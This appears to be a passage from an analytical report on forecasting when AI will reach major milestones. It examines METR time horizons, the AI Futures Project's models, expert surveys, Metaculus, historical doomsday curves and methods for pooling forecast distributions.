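The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A company can multiply a small part of its budget much faster than the whole, so this source of growth weakens once reinforcement learning takes up a large share.

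### How METR arrives at a horizon

METR's suite as of January 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the AI, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

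probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is roughly 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

That gap amounts to 3.4 doublings. At a doubling time of 131 days, a forecaster who thinks AI must succeed 80% of the time to replace an engineer will therefore arrive at a date about 440 days later than one who accepts 50%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar, that a chart based on it does not address reliability at all, and that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% success gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number is not credible because the curve fits badly for very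 easy tasks. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure 99% horizons properly. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons do. That is a reasonable guess about the trend, but the current 99% horizon is still unknown.

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which flattened them slightly. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is only a third of a doubling, or about six weeks at the 131-day rate. The three doubling times in the table predate the correction and are probably a little too short.

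The same analysis tried other reasonable choices, and most of them lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6:

- **Failures on easy tasks.** AI agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes, which forces the fitted curve to be flatter. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.
- **Public tasks.** About 15% of the tasks are publicly available. Without them, the horizon is 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that a few tasks at which the model happens to excel explain the difference.
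- **Errors in the human times.** METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. About one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. The tasks with the longest labels are more likely to be overestimates, and correcting for this could take 25–40% off the horizon.

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range spans 3.7 doublings, almost as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to a working month. A trend fitted to many models is steadier than the estimate for any one model, but a forecaster who simply counts forward from the latest model carries all of that estimate's error into the forecast.

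The interval is so wide because the fit depends on tasks that the model fails. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so there was little evidence of where its success rate would fall below half. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite has much longer tasks, which should help, although Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates.

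### Whether the trend carries over to real research

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, measured by the time they need to do it. METR (2026) tries to correct the misreading that an AI system with this horizon can work alone for 12 hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The people used for comparison are also outsiders to the project, similar to new hires or freelancers according to METR, and need much longer than someone who already knows the code.

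Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks METR's measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He criticises METR for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people from its own circles. He also lists ways the tasks differ from real work, most of which METR acknowledges: a computer can score all of them, none involves other people or agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences.

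These objections matter less for the growth rate of time horizons than for their length. If METR's tasks made every model's horizon look ten times too long, the error would delay any milestone by 3.3 doublings without changing the doubling time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives this view some support, reporting similar exponential trends but very different horizons in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use.

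Ramez Naam makes the more damaging claim that the error is growing. According to Naam, AI at Google succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after an adjustment in AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by about five doublings, or 22 months if task length doubles every 131 days. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. If that continued, adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not be enough.

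An insider might do a job in a tenth of the time that METR's contractors need, which could account for a factor of ten in the gap. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because the record covers only four months at one company, and researchers may hand over vaguer and more difficult work as agents improve, which would hide progress. Still, METR's own November results point the same way. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a trend in checkable tasks may be a poor guide to the judgement that directing research requires. Extrapolating to month-long programming tasks is therefore much safer than extrapolating to an automated researcher.

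### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses time horizons as part of a larger model. The model is based on effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. It projects effective compute from the growth of chips and research staff and from the help AI gives to research. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model converts it into a required amount of effective compute. Once effective compute reaches that amount in the model, automated coders speed up research further.

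In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained why Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That model's 80% horizon was 70 minutes, which is 10.7 doublings short of a working year. At a steady 4 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in September 2029. The shorter doubling time saves 16 months in this calculation and the lower requirement saves 6, but the result is still more than a year later than his median. A mid-2028 median is hard to reach unless growth is faster than exponential.

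In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose that the first takes 131 days and every later one takes 10% less:

| 50% horizon, starting from 12 hours | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | 498 days | 432 days |
| Working year | 967 days | 708 days |
| 40 working years | 1,664 days | 966 days |
| Infinite | Never | 1,310 days |

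An infinite horizon would mean that AI succeeds at least half the time on any task a person could do, however long. The horizon may grow faster as it lengthens, because someone who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year project, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. AI may also speed up its own development. However, long projects supply few examples to learn from and depend more on judgement, which could slow the growth.

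Past data are not much help in choosing between the curves. After three doublings, the two curves in the table are only 38 days apart, while a single measured horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which moves its date by 131 days each way. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, argues that the measurements are compatible with more than one growth law. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) counts this dispute among the model's "huge weaknesses" and adds that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

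Critics of the group's earlier model, which accompanied *AI 2027*, had focused on the same assumption. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the model's faster-than-exponential curve had little justification and did not fit past horizons well. He also showed that the starting horizon hardly affected the result. The table shows why. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, whether it starts at 12 hours or 12 seconds. Any forecast from such a curve depends mostly on the assumed shrinkage, the number with the least evidence behind it.

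GPT-5 provided another early test in August 2025. A commenter under *tdko's Shortform*, by tdo (2025), noted that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the curve from *AI 2027* required 4 hours by the end of the year. He could not see how any model would close an eightfold gap in that time, and none did. But METR's chart, as Naam reproduces it, shows Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026, so the curve was off by months, less than the commenter had reason to expect.

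The group has also graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario moves from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the figure to about 75%, which gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay these dates, before counting any help from AI. The grading is not independent, and the result depends on how the predictions are weighted. In February, averaging over individual predictions gave 75% instead of 65%. Still, most forecasters don't publish specific numbers and check them, and this check shows that the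 forecast was moderately too fast.

To rely less on time horizons, the August update added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. This method extrapolates uplift minus one, so if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, successive doublings give 2 times, 3 times and 5 times. Uplift is closer to the milestone than time horizons are, but someone still has to decide how large an uplift an automated coder would provide.

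Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in the group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given the same milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

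The change rests on METR's report on Anthropic. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for the report, according to Mother Jones. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration. The AI Futures Project takes this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* predicted for five months later. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4 times if its share stayed at 80%. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi agrees that dates should move closer but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can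 lead to dramatic differences in dates.

### Curves that reach infinity on a particular day

The most famous finite-date forecast has just expired. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

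On this curve, population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves, and becomes infinite in November 2026. The three authors gave that date an uncertainty of about five and a half years either way. They chose the title partly for effect, but the curve fitted the data very well and continued to fit for decades.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
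| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

World population was still above the doomsday curve in 1990, but the growth law had failed long before then. On the curve, the growth rate keeps rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. For most of history, more people had meant more inventions and more food, which allowed still more people. Once families in richer countries began to have fewer children, that feedback broke, but the effect took thirty years to show in the total population. Someone watching for a similar failure in an AI trend can check the doubling time, which would lengthen well before the horizon fell obviously below the curve.

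David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applies a related growth law to world output since 10,000 BCE. He adds random shocks that can delay the explosion or bring it forward, so the model yields a probability distribution over dates, with a median of 2047. This improves on predicting a single day because it allows for the unevenness of history. But the distribution covers only those shocks and leaves out the chance that the growth law stops applying, which is how von Foerster's forecast failed. World output has grown more slowly in recent decades than the long-run pattern would suggest.

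Roodman took the result as a sign that the long-run economy is less stable than steady modern growth makes it look. He did not expect output to become infinite. A good fit of this kind is evidence that a feedback loop operated during the years it covers. Roodman's fit also shows that growth of a few per cent a year should not be assumed to be permanent. The date at which the curve becomes infinite is much weaker evidence, because it depends entirely on the feedback continuing under conditions that nobody has observed.

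### Starting from the years of failure

A forecaster can also ask what date would be reasonable with no trend at all. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson treats the effort to build AGI as a series of attempts that began with the field's founding workshop in 1956. The simplest version counts each year as one attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *F*, and *n* years have since passed without success, then

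chance of success next year = 1 / (*F* + *n*)

chance of success within *m* years = *m* / (*F* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Every failure lowers the estimate a little, as it would for someone trying keys in a lock without knowing whether any of them fits. The starting chance is a judgement. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious technologies that serious researchers had pursued, and with famous mathematical conjectures, and settled on a central value of 1 in 300 and a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. After 70 years of failure, at the end of 2026, the formulas give:

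| Chance in the first year | In 2027 | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6% |

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because AI companies now do far more in a year than the whole field did in the 1970s. Davidson also let the number of attempts grow with research staff and computing power, which raises the near-term chances. In 2021, his overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

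These numbers leave out current AI capabilities by design, so they are not an alternative to a trend model. They show how strong the evidence from a trend must be. Moving from 8% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12. That seems achievable, because AI that completes week-long programming tasks and writes most of a leading developer's code would have been surprising in 2026 if AGI were still many decades off. Moving from 0.3% to 50% for the single year 2027 requires a ratio of about 370. Even if the growing effort of recent years cuts that tenfold, the evidence would have to favour 2027 over all later years by a factor of 37. METR can measure AI's time horizon only to within a factor of two, which is too imprecise to distinguish 2027 from even 2029 that strongly.

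## Dates from expert surveys and forecasting panels

Someone who distrusts trend models can instead ask many informed people for a date and let each decide which evidence matters. AI Impacts ran the best-known surveys of this kind in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The largest, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI venues.

### From three answers to a curve

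Participants in these surveys each give three numbers for a milestone, without seeing or drawing a probability curve. Half estimate the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. The other half receive three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and estimate the probability that it will have happened by each.

AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three numbers and averages the curves year by year. If three people's curves are at 90%, 50% and 10% in 2045, the average is 50%, so 2045 becomes the group's median date. Yet one person is nearly sure the milestone will have arrived by then, and another is nearly sure it won't have.

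The fitted curves are gamma distributions, which have only two parameters, so they usually cannot match all three answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) gives the example of a participant who put a 90% chance on an event happening within 150 years, where the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. When he tried flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the group's combined forecast hardly changed. The rule for combining the curves and the wording of the questions both affect the forecast more.

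### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asks about the end of human work in two ways. One question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when, for any occupation, people could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply. These were the median answers in 2023:

| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
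| **Asked for a date** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| **Asked for a probability** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Participants asked when the automation of all tasks would reach a 50% probability answered 20 years. Those asked for the probability by a given date put it at 30% in 20 years and 50% in 40. Adamczewski notes that asking about fixed dates systematically produces later predictions, and the pattern also appears for single jobs such as retail salesperson. The published median combines both halves of the sample, so it is partly a compromise between the two wordings.

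The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is larger, and the dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second milestone should come no later than the first. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2116. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether the participants really expect AI that is better than people at everything to go unused for generations. The paper has no explanation for the gap either.

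People may picture a surgeon or a judge when asked about an "occupation", and a small piece of computer work when asked about a "task". The change of wording moved the date by 69 years, far more than any new evidence about AI has moved it between surveys. Many participants probably had no settled view of the date before taking the survey.

Adamczewski found that the earlier date has received far more publicity than the later one. He prefers a single estimate that combines the two questions and uses the median participant's probability for each year instead of the average. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But the middle half of participants gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

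### Results from 2016 to 2024

In 2016 the median date for automating all tasks was 2061, 45 years ahead. The later surveys gave these dates:

| Survey | All tasks, 50% chance | Distance from the survey | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, but participants had answered in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The 2042 date therefore does not measure what researchers think now. One answer from the same survey already looks badly wrong, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The median participant expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054.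 OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm it.

The dates have moved earlier each time, but that alone does not justify subtracting a few more years in advance. Revisions to a good forecast should have no predictable direction, because a forecaster who knows she will think the event is closer next year should think so already. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. But most of the movement in AI Impacts' figure for tasks came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and a single large surprise explains that about as well as a lasting habit of caution does.

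An older survey also makes the trend look less steady. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom report answers collected in 2012 and 2013 and reposted in 2025. The median participant gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Their milestone was easier, since machines only had to do most professions as well as a typical person. Still, after a decade of major progress, the experts' headline date is about the same.

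### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, while the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, surveys the same panel repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

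The institute counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available and meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first gave the probability that most of them will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then gave a date, assuming this happens. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

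Both dates therefore leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not recognise AGI this century. To include it, multiply the conditional chance for each year by 80%:

| By the end of | Experts' chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the published median. With the same conditional dates, the overall median would have been about 2053 if the experts had been 90% sure of AGI this century, and after 2065 if they had been 60% sure. These dates combine the median answers to two questions, so they need not match any one panelist's forecast.

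The AI Impacts median is 2042, earlier than the institute's, even though its all-tasks question includes physical work, which should make the milestone harder to reach. Its participants also answered 16 months before the institute's panel, before much of the recent progress. The institute's question requires a commercial product and the agreement of most panelists, which might add a few years. The rest of the gap presumably comes from whom the two organisations asked and how.

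A question about what panelists will agree on has a clear answer, but the results are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be slow would still answer about 25% if she expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out, according to comments under the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

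The panel also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that its effect will rank with that of agriculture and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, which exceeds the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, partly because the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians. But some experts may also expect AI to transform society before it can outperform top professionals at nearly everything. If so, the transformation would come earlier than a forecast date for AGI suggests.

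### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus leaves its questions open, so forecasters can revise their dates at any time. Its easier AGI question is about a "weakly general" system, a single program that can pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore every room of an old Atari game. The harder question requires a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly in many academic subjects and in programming, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

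In July 2026, Metaculus's median forecasts were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the harder one, each from nearly 2,000 forecasters. Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces a chart in which Metaculus's average time to AGI falls from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. That rapid fall has not continued, since the median forecast for the harder system was still about six years away in July.

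These tests are specific enough to settle disputes, but some have little to do with a singularity. An AI system could take over AI research while robots still struggled with model cars, which would leave the harder question open. The easier question could also stay open because nobody had set up the Atari test.

### How past dates have fared

People were predicting dates for runaway progress before computers existed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended a law of acceleration that he had based on the growth of coal output, and he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat him as an overlooked forerunner of those who later predicted a singularity.

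Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) and found that over a third gave a date 16 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and like those that had already failed. The median in AI Impacts' latest survey, 18 years ahead, falls in the same range. Such a date is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest people but far enough away that few will check it. This convenience cannot fully explain the survey results, though, because the 2016 median was 45 years ahead.

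The old failed forecasts that could be checked gave dates that were too early, but recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too late. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared forecasts from its 2022 tournament with what happened, and Todd has scored more recent predictions. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports an extreme case, in which AI passed the level forecast for the end of 2025 a year early.

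| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did, in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 | Median below 24% | 24% by the end of 2024 |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
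| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He reckons that anyone who read the leaders' six months as six to 18 months would have done well. Todd had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the finding favors his earlier position, but he also counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

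The experts' answers to the institute's questions about time horizons show where their underestimates might come from. When the spring survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means one doubling about every seven months. But the median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2030. Eight hours is only 1.2 doublings from 3.4, so the answers imply that each doubling would then take between two and three years. METR has recorded no such slowdown. The experts may have had reasons to expect one, but people also tend to name a round year that is neither soon nor far off when they aren't thinking in doublings.

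Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The forecasts that were too slow have a common cause. Todd attributes much of his own error to doubting that the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and other forecasters who shared that doubt would have missed several questions at once. A dozen wrong answers may therefore amount to only one or two independent mistakes.

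### What short questions show about distant ones

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years. They improve partly by finding out when they were wrong, and nobody can get that feedback yet on a date in the 2050s. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the accuracy of the political experts Tetlock had studied earlier fell towards chance on questions about five years ahead. A strong record on short-term questions is therefore good evidence of care and numeracy, but much weaker evidence that someone can forecast thirty years ahead.

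A poor record on short-run forecasts counts against a distant date only if both depend on the same assumption. Suppose one panelist's median is 2050 because she thinks AI's time horizons will soon stop growing. If they keep doubling every few months, she should bring the date forward. Another panelist may give the same year because he thinks companies and regulators will take decades to adopt what laboratories invent. Even repeated surprises about AI's progress in mathematics don't count against his view, and the lack of much change in employment figures mildly supports it. Readers can't tell these two views apart in surveys that publish only dates, which is a good reason to read the panelists' written explanations.

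The opposite mistake is to trust a distant date because the early part of the forecast came true. Von Foerster's population curve was accurate for thirty years after he published it, and then failed.

### Who counts as an expert

For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less at those venues than they used to. Those researchers know the most about unreleased models, but their careers, and often their shareholdings, depend on AI's success.

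Academic samples may also lean towards optimism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys can overrepresent people who believe in their field's potential, because pessimists are less likely to enter it. Specialists in AGI forecasting are even more self-selected. The trend modellers at the AI Futures Project, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, chose their work partly because they thought the subject was urgent.

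Forecast dates can vary widely with the sample and the definition of AGI. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers, the news site Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The sample is too small to represent the field, but two-thirds of these researchers put AGI no later than 2031, while AI Impacts' participants gave 2042 for a much stricter test. Just over half of those polled also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so many of those who expect it soon must be counting on a discovery that nobody has yet made.

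Fisher and Severini doubt that technical knowledge settles the matter. They argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who don't disagree on three questions that machine-learning research cannot answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technical progress as a whole tends to accelerate. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who attributed his worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed". They want a wider range of people to count as experts in these debates.

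Their argument is strongest for distant dates and for effects on society. An engineer who has used a model due for release next year knows things about 2027 that a historian doesn't, but that advantage disappears in forecasts about the 2040s. By then, the date may depend more on how quickly hospitals, armies and tax offices change the way they work. Few of the people AI Impacts surveyed have expertise in that subject.

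## Combining forecasts into one distribution

Someone who finds both the trend models and the surveys partly credible needs a way to combine their forecasts. Statisticians use the term pooling for applying a fixed rule that turns several probability distributions into one. With the same forecasts, one rule can give twice the probability of an early arrival that another gives.

### Three rules applied to three forecasters

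Suppose three invented forecasters give dates for the same AI milestone:

| Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2027 | 2029 | 2040 | 60% |
| Ben | 2028 | 2036 | 2060 | 25% |
| Cleo | 2032 | 2050 | 2100 | 5% |

Each date means the end of that year. We assume that each forecast's cumulative probability starts from zero at the end of 2026 and rises in straight lines between the points in the table. The last 10% of each forecast is for dates after 2100 or for "never".

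One way to pool is to average the probabilities for each year:

pooled probability = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

For 2030 this is the average of 60%, 25% and 5%, which is 30%.

Another rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds *o* of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The odds for 2030 are 1.5 for Ada, 0.33 for Ben and 0.053 for Cleo. Their product is 0.026, the cube root of that is 0.30, and odds of 0.30 correspond to a probability of 23%.

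The remaining rule averages dates instead of probabilities. The pooled 10% date is the average of the three 10% dates, and likewise for every other percentile. This gives a 10% date of 2029, a median of 2038 and a 90% date of 2067. The chance by 2030 is then about 15%.

| Rule | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 30% | 58% | 2028 | 2036 | 2100 |
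| Geometric mean of odds | 23% | 62% | 2028 | 2036 | 2100 |
| Average the dates | 15% | 53% | 2029 | 2038 | 2067 |

The medians are within two years of one another, so a headline that gave only the median would hide most of the difference.

The rules also respond differently to extreme answers. If Cleo lowered her chance for 2030 from 5% to 0.1%, the averaged probability would fall from 30% to 28%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 23% to 7%. If she said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever Ada and Ben thought. Averaging dates gives the most distant date the most influence. If Cleo moved her 90% date from 2100 to 2300, the pooled 90% date would move from 2067 to 2133.

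### Which rule keeps disagreement visible

The difference is clearest when two confident forecasters disagree completely. Dora's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2030, and Finn's is centred on 2060. Both curves have a standard deviation of three years, so each forecaster is about 95% sure of being right to within six years.

Averaging Dora's and Finn's probabilities gives a curve with two humps and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2063, while averaging their dates gives a single hump at 2045 and an interval from 2041 to 2049. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for their cumulative probabilities gives an even narrower interval, from 2044 to 2046. Dora and Finn each thought those years almost impossible, but someone who saw only this pooled curve would think they confidently agreed on them.

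Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, derives the general result. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, measures how spread out a distribution is. When one averages probabilities,

variance of the pool = average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their mean dates

For Dora and Finn, the variance is 9 + 225 = 234, so the standard deviation is about 15 years. If we average dates instead, the variance of the pool is at most the average of the individual variances. It does not depend on how far apart the forecasts are, so it would be the same if Finn had chosen 2031 or 2200.

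Averaging dates is appropriate for interpolation. In Cooke's example, experts have estimated a pollutant's sideways spread at 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and someone needs an estimate for 15 kilometres. Averaging probabilities can make the estimate at 15 kilometres more uncertain than the one at 20, which makes no sense. Similarly, a forecaster who has given dates for an easy and a hard AI milestone could average them to get a rough distribution for a milestone halfway between them in difficulty. This reasoning doesn't apply to combining different people's opinions about the same milestone.

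In his essay for Forethought, Ord looks at 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. He thinks a reasonable approach is to mix the three distributions by averaging their probabilities. The three had answered the same question at the same time, so their curves could be combined without conversion.

### Arguments for averaging probabilities or odds

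Averaging probabilities is correct for someone who thinks one of several forecasters has the right model but cannot tell which. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging for this reason. It also objects that the geometric mean of odds breaks the basic rule that the probability of getting either of two mutually exclusive outcomes is the sum of their probabilities.

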